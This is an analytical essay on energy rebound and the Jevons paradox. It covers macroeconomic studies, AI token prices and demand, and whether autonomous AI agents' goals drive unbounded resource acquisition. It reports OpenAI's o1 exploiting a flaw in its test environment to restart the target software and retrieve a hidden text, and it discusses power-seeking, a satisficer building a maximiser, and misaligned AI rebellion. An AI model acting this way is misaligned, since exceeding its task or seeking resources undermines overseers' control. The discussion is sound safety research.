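Estimates vary widely around the averages. In a model of the United Kingdom, a 5% efficiency gain in all industries produced a rebound of 27% for electricity and 31% for other energy. The same gain in a model of Scotland produced 131% and 134%, mainly because of trade. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so its exports grow when its power becomes cheaper to produce. A region can therefore show backfire partly because it takes business from its neighbours. In a model of German industry, rebound was smaller for the world than for Germany alone, because German firms that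 became more competitive displaced production abroad.

Assumptions that have nothing to do with energy can matter as much. In the British model, rebound for electricity rose from 21% to 47% when the researchers let the supply of labour respond to wages. Across the 21 studies, tests with different assumptions gave results from −5% to 250%. The most influential assumption is how easily firms can substitute energy for other inputs, and the estimates conflict. Gillingham and colleagues consider these models useful for exploring how rebound might work but are not convinced that they show its size, which seems right. The models also share much of their structure, so the many results above 50% are weaker evidence than 21 independent measurements would be.

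Studies based on historical data disagree too. One covering 55 countries found a rebound of 90% in the short run and −36% in the long run. The negative figure would mean that efficiency eventually saves more energy than engineers expect. Another study estimated rebounds for individual countries ranging from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues call implausible. Part of the problem may be comparing countries as if they all had access to the same technology. *Energy efficiency and energy rebound across heterogeneous technologies* (2026), which uses data on 85 countries, drops that assumption and finds that the differences in technology matter.

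Growth-accounting studies estimate an average rebound of 46%, which is probably too low. They measure the gain in efficiency as the fall in energy use per dollar of GDP. If machines become twice as efficient and people respond by using twice as much of what the machines provide, while GDP stays the same, energy use per dollar does not change. The method therefore shows no efficiency gain and misses a rebound of 100%.

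### Finding an efficiency shock in economic data

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Macroeconomic Time-Series Evidence That Energy Efficiency Improvements Do Not Save Energy*, tried to measure rebound with as little economic theory as possible. They used a structural vector autoregression, a small set of equations that forecasts several quantities from their recent values. Their main version uses US energy use, energy prices and GDP.

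1. The equations forecast all three quantities for the next month from their values in previous months.
2. The researchers compare the forecasts with what happened. The errors are often related, because an unexpected boom, for example, raises GDP and energy use together.
3. An algorithm separates the errors into three underlying "shocks" that are as independent of each other as possible. Similar algorithms can separate two voices that two microphones have both picked up.
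4. The researchers interpret the shock with the largest immediate effect on energy use as a change in efficiency, because changes in GDP and energy prices do not explain it.
5. They use the equations to follow energy use after such a shock. If it falls by 1% at first and is still 0.5% lower four years later, rebound after four years is 50%.

Prices and GDP can change in response to the shock, so the estimate can include economy-wide effects that a study of drivers or households leaves out. The table shows the estimates from one version of the separating algorithm, and the other three gave similar results.

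| US data | After 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1992–2016 | 78% | 94% | 101% | 101% |
| Quarterly, 1973–2016 | 61% | 90% | 116% | 123% |
| Quarterly, 1992–2016 | 58% | 91% | 109% | 107% |

After four years, the uncertainty range for the share of the saving lost is 91–110% in the monthly data and 81–138% in the longer quarterly series. The results are therefore compatible with either modest backfire or modest savings. They suggest that efficiency gains leave American energy use roughly where it would have been without them, which is a weaker claim than Jevons's that efficiency increases consumption.

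In *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021) extended the method to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and repeated it for the United States. With only three quantities in the equations, the effect of something else on energy use could be mistaken for the effect of efficiency. To reduce this risk, they condensed 41 to 56 other economic series for each country, such as unemployment, exchange rates and industrial production, into two summary variables and added these to the equations. Rebound after two years ranged from 78% to 101%, and the range of uncertainty included 100% in every country.

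*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) estimates rebound at the peaks and troughs of the American business cycle from 1976 to 2024, allowing the relationships between the quantities to change over time. Rebound was close to 100% throughout, and most of the saving was gone within about three years. In the monthly data, backfire appeared only in the early 1990s, at the start of a decade of falling energy prices and rapid growth. On these estimates, backfire in the United States would occur only under particular conditions.

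### Where the method can fail

These three studies agree closely, but they share a method and therefore its weaknesses. The most serious is that, in step 4, the researchers infer the efficiency improvement from a fall in energy use that their other variables cannot explain, and such a fall can have other causes. Suppose that unusual weather reduces energy use for a month and that the data are not fully corrected for it. Energy use then returns to normal because the weather does, but the method would count the return as a rebound of 100%. Any temporary disturbance that is mistaken for an efficiency improvement pushes the estimate towards 100%. Santetti's results are especially exposed to this problem because they use deviations of energy use from its trend, which tend to fade whatever caused them.

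The method also misses any rebound that occurs at once. A carmaker may put a more efficient engine into a heavier car, so part of the saving never shows up in energy use. Bruns and colleagues calculate that if the data show only three-quarters of the true improvement, a true rebound of 50% appears as 33%, and one of 125% appears as 133%. The error is small when true rebound is near 100%, so this weakness is less worrying for their main result.

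The estimates also don't reliably capture efficiency gains that arrive with other innovations. If a new machine saves both labour and energy, the equations may attribute its effects to the GDP shock. The estimates therefore apply to improvements that affect energy alone, whereas Jevons's steam engines transformed whole industries.

To separate the shocks reliably, the algorithm also requires that no more than one of them follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Tests on Berner and colleagues' data could not rule out that several did. A more traditional method gave similar answers, which is some reassurance.

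Stern, a co-author of two of these studies, acknowledges that it is easy to question whether the method has found efficiency improvements at all. He thinks a different study, by Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin, is probably the most credible so far. They fitted a model of economic growth to American data for 1960–2011 and found a rebound of 102%. In their model, however, efficiency improves because energy-using equipment becomes cheaper or energy becomes more expensive. Cheaper equipment always raises energy use in the model, so a large rebound is partly built into this result too.

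### Why rising energy use does not prove backfire

Between 1971 and 2018, world GDP grew by an average of 3.1% a year and primary energy use by 2.0%, so energy use per dollar of GDP fell while total energy use rose. This pattern would appear even if there were no rebound, though people often cite it as evidence for the Jevons paradox.

Suppose an economy's output doubles while its energy efficiency rises by 25%. Energy use then rises by 60%, because 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. If output would have doubled anyway, thanks to a growing population and better medicine, energy use would also have doubled without the efficiency gain. The gain then saved as much energy as engineers expected, and rebound is zero. But if output would have grown by only 50% without the gain, energy use would also have risen by only 50%. The gain then increased energy use, and rebound is 133%. The recorded figures are the same in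 both cases, which differ only in what would have happened without the gain.

Gillingham and colleagues say that a proper test would compare a world with the improvement to one without it. They also say that the few studies that inferred backfire from historical data had not appeared in economics journals, where standards for showing cause and effect tend to be higher. They wrote this before the work by Bruns and colleagues, but their first objection applies to any study that cannot observe both worlds.

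Comparisons between countries get slightly closer to such a test. Stern describes research by Arthur van Benthem, who found that developing countries use about as much energy per dollar of GDP as today's rich countries did at the same income. Yet the cars and appliances on sale there are much more efficient than those rich countries had at that stage. The savings have disappeared partly because people now buy more energy-intensive goods. This counts as rebound if efficiency made those goods cheap enough to buy, but not if people would have bought them anyway as they grew richer. Rob Hart built a model to separate the two explanations, and attributed the loss of about half of the expected saving to rebound and the rest of the gap to rising income.

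Lighting raises the same difficulty. Over three centuries, people spent a constant share of GDP on light while lamps became far more efficient. If demand for light grows in proportion to income, and better lamps explain the whole fall in the price of light, rebound was 100%. If demand grows faster than income, economic growth explains more of the increase in light use, and rebound was lower. In either case, rebound was probably far above the 6.3% measured in German homes. Households that already have enough light use little more when they get better bulbs, whereas the historical increase included lighting for streets, factories and millions of people who previously had very little.

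### What carries over to a single AI agent

The measured percentages do not transfer to an AI agent, because the response depends on how fast the value of extra output falls, and studies of human households don't measure that for an AI. Direct rebound in rich countries is low because drivers run out of hours and rooms get warm enough. An AI that values each further digit of pi would never have enough digits, while an AI that only has to keep a building at 21°C would stop needing more heat sooner than a family does.

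Rebound near 100% in a whole economy is also a poor guide to what an AI agent would do. It combines the choices of millions of people, many of whom have unmet needs and nearly all of whom can find something else to buy. An agent with several goals resembles them in one respect, because it can use energy saved on one goal for the others, even when no money is involved. An agent with a single goal can only use the saved energy to produce more of the same output or to become more capable.

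If an AI buys power from the same grid as everyone else, its savings make electricity cheaper for other customers, who then use more, so total consumption would fall by less than the AI's own. This price effect disappears if the AI generates its own power.

Some of the growth channel still works without a market. If an agent designs better cooling for one computer, the design may work in all its other computers, just as lighter aircraft can lead to lighter cars. Most of the simulations assume a breakthrough that costs nothing, and an agent that improves its own software comes close to this because copying the new version takes almost no resources.

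With software, researchers should be able to tell backfire from growth more easily. They cannot rerun the American economy without an efficiency gain, but they can start two copies of an agent with the same goal in the same simulated environment, make one more efficient, and compare how much energy each tries to obtain.

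## Cost per task and total use in AI computing

AI computing is a case in which researchers can watch rebound as it happens. The cost of a given piece of work has fallen enormously since 2023, while spending on AI and the electricity use of data centres have grown. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, read and write text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. The energy they use is the product of three quantities:

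energy = number of tasks × tokens per task × energy per token

Better chips and software lower the third quantity. Whether total energy use falls depends on how much cheaper tokens raise the first two.

### Cheaper tokens

Prices are easier to observe than energy use, and the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fastest. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability, measured by scores on standard tests. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

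Buyers mostly took this gain in the form of better models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, the average price in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged from about $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median test score of the models used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) similarly found that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, while prices in the top class show no clear trend. The top class includes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average.

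In 2026 the average price fell as well. Citing figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September.

A lower price doesn't always mean greater efficiency. If a supplier accepts a thinner profit margin, each token still takes as much energy as before. Du's analysis suggests that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. Ramp's chief economist attributes the 2026 decline to price cuts by the AI companies and to customers choosing simpler models. Engineering also contributed. OpenAI said that improving the low-level software that runs GPT-5.6 had helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%, but that meeting demand would also take more computing power.

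Published figures for energy per token are rarer. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a figure of 0.0005 watt-hours, or half a kilowatt-hour per million tokens. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 5 cents, about 7% of the 68 cents that businesses paid. An improvement that saved only electricity would barely change the price, so the elasticity of demand would have to be above about 14 for it to backfire. But a better algorithm also finishes sooner and frees the chip for other work, which lowers most of the remaining costs too, so it can affect demand far more than the electricity savings alone would.

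### Growing totals

Efficiency has held down the energy use of computing before. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, computation in data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%, to about 205 terawatt-hours (TWh). Electricity use per unit of computation must therefore have fallen by about 84%.

Consumption has roughly doubled since then. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put it at about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, along with 176 TWh for American data centres in 2023 and forecasts of 325–580 TWh for 2028.

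AI doesn't account for all of this growth. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) dates the acceleration to 2017, years before chatbots became popular, and attributes it to cloud computing, online video and social media as well as AI. Estimates of AI's share vary widely, because companies publish little data and AI is becoming harder to separate from other computing.

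Spending is also rising. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, which implies a total of about $280 billion. Suppliers are building ahead of this demand. Roytburg puts their investment at roughly 2% of GDP a year, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a goal of adding a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A year at that rate would add about 455 TWh of annual electricity consumption if everything ran constantly, more than all data centres used in 2024. These plans are based on expected demand, so they are weak evidence of how buyers respond to lower prices.

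Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023 and that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. It quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as calling this the "Jevons paradox in action". But the two figures cover different periods. Ramp's price series peaked in March 2026, so businesses were probably paying more per token during part of the time in which spending doubled. A more likely explanation for the rise in spending during those months is that better models were worth more to businesses.

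The top 1% of spenders on Ramp cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. From the start of that month, OpenAI's average price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22%. If the prices these spenders paid fell by similar amounts, they bought roughly 15–45% more tokens per employee, which would put their price elasticity of demand below one.

### How strongly demand responds

If energy per token falls by the same percentage as the price, the break-even elasticity is one, as in other markets. If the price falls only because profit margins shrink, energy per token stays the same, so any increase in the number of tokens raises energy use.

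The most direct estimates come from OpenRouter's data. Demirer and colleagues compared suppliers of the same model, while Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI*, compared different models. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers OpenAI's sharp price cuts to two new models, Luna and Terra, in the summer of 2026. The table's elasticities for Luna and Terra follow from its price and usage figures, measured against an OpenAI model without a discount.

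| Source | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Cheap and expensive models | 0.05–0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Suppliers of the same open model | 1.11 |
| OpenRouter | Luna, at 90% off | about 1.1 |
| OpenRouter | Terra, at 60% off | about 1.8 |
| Hull and Sattath | Cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Hull and Sattath | Cloud computing, recent studies | 0.5–0.94 |

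The lowest estimate is almost certainly too low because better models cost more and attract more use, which hides the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues say they do not try to establish cause and effect.

Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the model fixed. Several companies may run the same open model, which anyone can download, and charge different prices for it. The researchers used 32,539 daily observations to measure how a supplier's share of the work changed with its price. They estimated an elasticity of 0.55 without adjusting for differences between models, and 1.11 after controlling for each model's popularity on each day and for lasting differences between suppliers. With a standard error of 0.22, the true value could easily be below one.

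Even an elasticity of 1.11 for one supplier implies a lower figure for the whole market. A supplier that cuts its price wins customers from its competitors, but if all suppliers cut prices together, none gains customers this way. OpenRouter's software also directs some requests to cheaper suppliers automatically, so some of the response doesn't come from users' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but they don't rule out a larger response over several years, because firms need time to find uses for language models.

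The discount experiment seems to show the opposite. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold at a tenth of the price, so spending on it rose by about 38%. Terra's use rose 5.6-fold at two-fifths of the price, so spending on it more than doubled. Use of Sol, which wasn't discounted, rose by only 11%. OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of the discounted models' gain in market share came from rival companies. That figure doesn't measure how many tokens were additional, because most rivals' volumes also grew.

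But all three models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and their use might have grown quickly anyway. Daily use of Luna and Terra was 38% higher in the first six days after OpenRouter's 50% discount ended than during the discount. Rising use at a higher price suggests that something besides price was driving adoption, so the elasticities of 1.1 and 1.8 are probably too high.

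The cloud-computing estimates cover rented computers in general, not AI specifically, and the 2013 figure is from when renting computers by the hour was still new. Together, these estimates make backfire from a short-run price cut look unlikely, but they provide little evidence about how demand responds over a decade.

The release of a cheap model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 raised the same question. *Photons = Tokens* puts the model's running costs at about a tenth of the prevailing rate. The paper claims that demand immediately exploded as document processing, translation and continuous code generation became affordable, but it gives no figures for demand.

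OpenRouter's records offer only partial support. DeepSeek's share of tokens there peaked at 20% in mid-2025, so many developers did want cheap tokens. But Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's use. Demirer and colleagues found that total token use did not jump above its existing trend around the period's major model releases, except when xAI released a coding model.

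OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. At 0.0005 watt-hours each, those would take about 0.05 TWh, or roughly 1/8,000 of the electricity data centres used in 2024. Its customers can switch models easily, so they probably respond to price more than a company that has built its software around one supplier does.

### More tokens for each task

Estimates from daily price changes can miss a slower response, in which developers redesign their products. Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* that cheap tokens encourage such redesigns. When tokens are cheap, a developer can have the model plan its work, search for information, use other software and check the result, instead of sending it one question and using its first answer. A single request may then trigger hundreds of steps.

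In their model, total token use is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens used for each, so its price elasticity is the sum of the elasticities of those two quantities. Suppose a 1% fall in price leads firms to complete 0.6% more tasks and to use 0.5% more tokens on each one. Each increase is smaller than the fall in price, but together they raise token use by 1.1%. If energy per token also fell by 1%, total energy use would rise slightly.

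Energy per task can also rise while energy per token falls. If energy per token halves but the new design uses three times as many tokens, each task takes 50% more energy. This is consistent with the definition of efficiency, because each task now produces a more reliable answer.

Zhang and Zhang then simulated a market in which the price of tokens halves. The simulated firms increased the depth of reasoning by 45%, the memory given to the model by 38% and the use of outside software by 25%, and the elasticity of total demand was 1.42. That elasticity is based on the simulation's assumptions, not on measurements of real developers. Their formal result shows how strongly designs must respond to price for spending to rise, but not whether they do in practice.

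*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues more broadly that reasoning models' demand for computing has no natural saturation point. People have only so many hours to watch videos, and earlier language models eventually ran short of human text to learn from. But a reasoning model can generate and check its own training material and use more computation on each answer. The paper predicts that even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would be used for deeper reasoning and wider deployment.

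Backfire requires more than the absence of a saturation point, however. The paper describes performance as improving with exponential growth in computation. If each doubling of computation brings the same improvement, and users value every improvement equally, their utility is logarithmic. In this borderline case, greater efficiency leaves energy use unchanged at a fixed cost. Energy use would rise only if each doubling were worth more than the last.

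That can happen when a model becomes good enough to do a job it previously could not do. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some groups of early users stayed with a new model much longer than later users did, with about 40% still active in the fifth month. They suggest that these users had found the first model able to handle their work, in which case a small improvement was worth a great deal to them.

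For other work, users already have all the ability they are willing to pay for. On Demirer and colleagues' scale, the models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation, although models scoring above 0.7 were available. Many large customers are also starting to economise. Roytburg reports that companies now set cheaper models as the default for their staff, and that the most advanced models' share of usage on Ramp fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

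### Savings and new demand outside the data centre

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) reject the prediction that better hardware and software will make AI's carbon footprint level off and then shrink, because a more efficient model doesn't imply lower total use. They consider the opposite "highly plausible". But they note that similar alarms about computing during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because forecasters had poor data and overlooked improvements in data centres. They don't assume that AI will follow the same path, and call for technology companies to publish more detailed figures.

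They also argue that electricity for data centres is only part of AI's effect on resources. More efficient hardware can encourage companies to replace working equipment sooner, for example, and AI can change how much energy other industries use. He and colleagues estimated the second effect for American commercial buildings, industry and freight. If AI reduces the energy needed for each unit of activity by a share g, total energy use stays the same when activity grows by

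break-even growth = g ÷ (1 − g)

A 25% growth in activity cancels a 20% saving, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and rebound is then 100%. New services that AI makes possible add to energy use, so less growth is needed for backfire.

The study's predictions differ by sector. At the midpoints of its assumed ranges, AI saves about 15% of the energy in the affected part of commercial buildings. Activity there grows by 12%, less than the 17.5% that would cancel the saving, so energy use falls. In freight, AI saves about 20%, but activity grows by 72%, far more than the 25% that would cancel the saving. With AI fully adopted, commercial buildings would use about 64 TWh less energy a year, while industry would use about 366 TWh more and transport about 328 TWh more. The net increase of about 630 TWh is more than three times the electricity that American data centres used in 2023, though it includes gas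 and petroleum as well as electricity.

He and colleagues found that the direction of change in each sector held in 88–99% of their simulations. But in all of those simulations they assumed that demand is more elastic in industry and freight than in commercial buildings, and they took their rebound estimates from studies of other technologies because none exist for AI in these sectors. The break-even formula is more dependable than the totals because it requires only the saving and the resulting growth in activity.

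### Customers' demand and an agent's demand

All this demand comes from people and organisations. Firms decide which tasks to automate, developers decide how many steps to allow for each, and finance departments can cut the budget. A reasoning model influences how many tokens it uses on a problem, but its developers shaped that behaviour in training, in some cases by rewarding longer deliberation. These figures don't measure how much computing power a model would obtain to pursue a goal of its own.

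Market demand for computation is not yet saturated, since firms still plan to spend more and better models make new kinds of work possible. But an autonomous agent does not necessarily have as wide a range of work left to do.

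## Which goals leave an AI wanting more

How an autonomous AI agent with a single goal responds to a gain in efficiency depends on that goal. In 2025 Bostrom distinguished resource-satiable values, which an agent can nearly fulfil with modest resources, from resource-insatiable values, which an agent can always fulfil appreciably better with more resources. Keeping one building at 21°C is a satiable goal, while making as many paperclips as possible, the standard example in this field, is an insatiable one.

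Better technology can satisfy some goals almost completely. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − e^(−Y), where Y is its efficiency A multiplied by its resources. With one unit of resource, it gets 63% of the greatest possible utility if A is 1, and more than 99.99% if A is 10. An agent whose utility is √Y gets 41% more utility from doubling its resources, however efficient it is, so no improvement in efficiency will satisfy it.

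| Goal | Effect of greater efficiency on demand, at a fixed cost | Demand if extra resources are free |
|---|---|---|
| A total to maximise | Jumps from nothing to everything once the output is worth the cost | Everything within reach |
| Diminishing returns | Rises if curvature is below 1, falls if it is above 1 | Everything within reach |
| A fixed target | Falls in proportion | No limit, unless the agent can be certain of success |
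| "Good enough" | Depends on which acceptable plan the agent picks | Depends on the plan |
| Output minus a charge for resources | Follows the underlying goal | The charge still limits it |

### Totals and diminishing returns

The middle column assumes a fixed cost, but an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips has none, because all it ever gives up is other paperclips. When it mines a tonne of ore, it gives up the paperclips it could have made with the energy that mining takes. If it learns to make twice as many paperclips from every resource, the ore and the energy are both worth twice as many paperclips. Better manufacturing therefore doesn't make the agent want more ore, because it already wanted every deposit that yields more paperclips than it takes to mine.

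Diminishing returns alone don't stop an agent from wanting more resources, because an agent that values paperclips still prefers to have one more, even if it adds almost no value. How quickly returns diminish affects demand only when getting more means giving up something else the agent cares about or risking what it already has.

An agent with several goals does face such trade-offs, but one insatiable goal may be enough to keep it seeking more resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects training to produce AIs with messy, many-part goals. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he argues that if a utility function has a hundred pieces, a little more energy can probably always help satisfy at least one of them slightly better.

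Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy and 100 goals. Ninety-nine of the goals have fixed targets that take one unit each, which leaves one unit for the last goal, a total to maximise. If the agent becomes twice as efficient at everything, the 99 targets take 49.5 units and the last goal gets 50.5. An efficiency gain can therefore turn a minor part of an agent's goals into its main use of energy. Whether the agent then seeks more than its 100 units depends on what it would lose by doing so. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if that loss is less than the small gain to the last goal.

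### The agent that makes 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues that an agent could pursue resources without limit even if its goal is a fixed target, such as making 32 paperclips, which seems the safest kind of goal. If the agent needs half as much energy per paperclip, it uses half as much to make all 32. But afterwards it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it can use more resources to check. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do.

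An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build defences around the planet, or computers that work out how best to run it.

Bostrom states explicitly that the argument requires the agent to face "no relevant cost". A small example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises the probability of success by half a percentage point, the second by a quarter of a point, and so on.

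- If a check costs the agent as much as losing 0.01 percentage points of success, it stops after six checks.
- If the cost is a hundred times lower, it stops after 13.
- If the cost is zero, it never stops.

If the agent becomes more efficient, so that each check takes half the energy and costs half as much, then in the first case it makes seven checks instead of six, and the energy it uses for checking falls by 42%. In the last case, it would use everything it could get with or without the improvement. Bostrom's example therefore shows that a limited goal doesn't limit demand when resources are free, but it gives no reason to think that efficiency raises the demand of an agent that has to pay for them.

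Gathering more resources may delay an AI's goal. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it because the person would have to wait longer. Bostrom also accepts that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if they have no easy way to do so or if rivals have already taken what is available.

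A different reply is that a goal need not concern the state of the world at all, because a utility function can score an agent's own actions as well as their results. This undercuts the last step of a common argument, which holds that a useful AI must have consistent preferences or others could exploit it, that consistent preferences amount to maximising a utility function, and that a utility maximiser wants ever more resources. A trading agent could score legal trades by their profit and give every illegal trade a zero. A chess program plays far better than any human while choosing only among legal moves, none of which gets it more hardware. Both can have perfectly consistent preferences without seeking ever more resources.

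This defeats the claim that decision theory makes advanced AI resource-hungry, but it leaves open what training will produce in practice. Developers can score a trading agent's daily profit much faster than they can establish whether every trade was legal, so they may find it easier to reward results than conduct. One remedy would be to train an unrestricted agent first, then train a second agent to imitate it except where the first breaks a rule. That might double the cost of training, and it only helps if the first agent isn't dangerous.

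### Good enough

An agent that satisfices accepts any plan that meets a set standard, such as a 95% chance of making 32 paperclips, so it has no reason to keep rechecking its work. But both making 32 paperclips in a workshop and turning a mountain into paperclips could meet that standard. If the agent picks the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, an efficiency gain lowers its demand, as with a fixed target. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, an efficiency gain may also allow more of the extravagant plans to meet the standard.

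In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that satisficing is unstable because a satisficer could accept a plan to build another AI that maximises, which would easily meet the satisficer's standard. He compares the satisficer to a very lazy person, for whom creating tireless genies to do the work might be the laziest option.

A satisficer may therefore build a maximiser, and how likely this is depends on how the satisficer chooses among plans. An agent that wants to save effort has little reason to design a powerful successor to get 32 paperclips while paperclips are easy to make and successors are hard. Progress in AI could reverse this. If copying and adjusting a capable AI takes less work than doing the job, an agent that counts only its own effort will prefer to delegate. A more efficient satisficer could then cause far more resource use than a less efficient one, even while using little itself.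 To prevent this, its goal would also have to count the resources its successor uses.

### Charging the agent for resources

Designers could avoid Bostrom's premise by penalizing resource use, so that the agent's score is the value of its output minus a deduction for every unit of energy it uses. The 32-paperclip agent would then stop checking after a while, even if energy were freely available.

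A charge that works today may fail after the agent improves, however. Consider an agent with utility 2√Y, which uses A/c² units of the resource when the charge is c. With efficiency and charge both at 1, it uses one unit. If its efficiency rises a hundredfold, it uses a hundred units, and designers would have to raise the charge to 10 to bring it back to one. For a goal with constant curvature η, the charge that keeps resource use constant is proportional to

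A^(1 − η)

If an agent has logarithmic utility (η = 1), the original charge is enough to keep its resource use from rising at every level of efficiency. If it maximises a total (η = 0), the charge has to rise as fast as efficiency. If the charge falls even slightly behind, the agent switches from using nothing to using everything it can reach. Designers can't tell how fast to raise the charge unless they know the curvature of the AI's goal.

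A cap on resource use avoids this difficulty. Better technology lets an agent limited to 10 kilowatts produce more, but not exceed that limit. But a cap has the same loophole as satisficing if it excludes power that other machines use on the agent's behalf.

### Would developers settle for an undemanding AI?

Yudkowsky also argues that AI companies wouldn't stop at an easygoing AI. In the MIRI essay, he writes that if OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered no one, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI can't solve the hardest problems, so it isn't the most profitable kind. If one company settled for one, a competitor would continue.

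Yudkowsky gives an example of an AI working hard. In a security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test system itself, started a new copy of the software and made it print the text. He attributes this persistence to training that rewarded the model for solving difficult problems.

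The example is good evidence that the model is persistent, but only weak evidence that it wants more resources. The model went to unexpected lengths to finish a task with a definite end, and an AI can work extremely hard within a task without wanting anything outside it, as chess programs do. Companies have commercial reasons to want agents like that. They don't want an agent to spend their money or take over their servers because it saw a use for them, and a programming agent can write equally good code if it cares only about the code. Customers also pay for the computation an AI uses, and many have begun to economise on it.

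These incentives may weaken as AIs become more capable. People who give an AI a broad responsibility, such as running a company or curing a disease, will find it harder to say where the task ends. Extra resources can also help with such a goal in many more ways than with a programming task. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore more convincing for AIs with wide authority than for the products most companies now buy.

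### Random desires and power-seeking theorems

Bostrom argues that AI agents would tend to acquire resources because resources help with a wide range of goals. Gallow examines what follows if a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In this model, a set of desires is a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. Gallow asks which option the agent would have a better than even chance of choosing in a given decision.

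For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each one over the other. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires still tends to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and give it more choices later, but finds no general tendency to acquire resources, improve technology or survive.

The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about the difference between having something and pursuing it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Some people reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. The same is true in the 32-paperclip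 case, where "no relevant cost" is partly a claim about what else the agent cares about.

Gallow's result means that we can't infer that an AI will want more resources just from knowing nothing about its goals. The result is less reassuring about actual AIs. Energy and money often keep options open, so an AI that tends to prefer more choices will sometimes look just like one that tends to acquire resources. Developers also don't draw goals at random. Gallow grants that training an AI for a task may make some desires much more likely than others, but sets that concern aside.

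In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that attempts to prove the point mathematically fall short of what the case for dangerous AI needs. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, works by counting goals. An agent that lets itself be switched off is left with one outcome, while an agent that stays on can still reach many. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent likes best, staying on serves most goals better.

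The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over outcomes, but training does not spread them that way. An agent can also keep its options open by holding on to the resources it has instead of acquiring more. Neither Gallow's random desires nor the count of goals measures curvature, so neither can be used to predict how an agent would respond to becoming more efficient.

### Training AIs to have diminishing returns

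If how many resources an AI wants depends on its goals, developers could try to influence how much it wants. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to value each extra amount of money or computing power less than the last. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It could still have any goal, such as making paperclips. The main purpose is to make a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, prefer modest, reliable payments to a risky rebellion.

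The proposed ideal is a utility function that rises towards a ceiling:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the value of extra wealth declines. This is the bounded function used above, with wealth in place of output. An AI with this function makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is, so trainers can score its choices without knowing what it already owns.

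*Risk-Averse AIs* describes several ways to instil this attitude:

- Developers could write it into the document that sets out how an AI should behave, and train on that document.
- They could train the AI on texts that describe AIs as risk-averse, or on answers to hypothetical choices.
- They could find the pattern of internal activity that goes with risk aversion and strengthen it while the AI runs.
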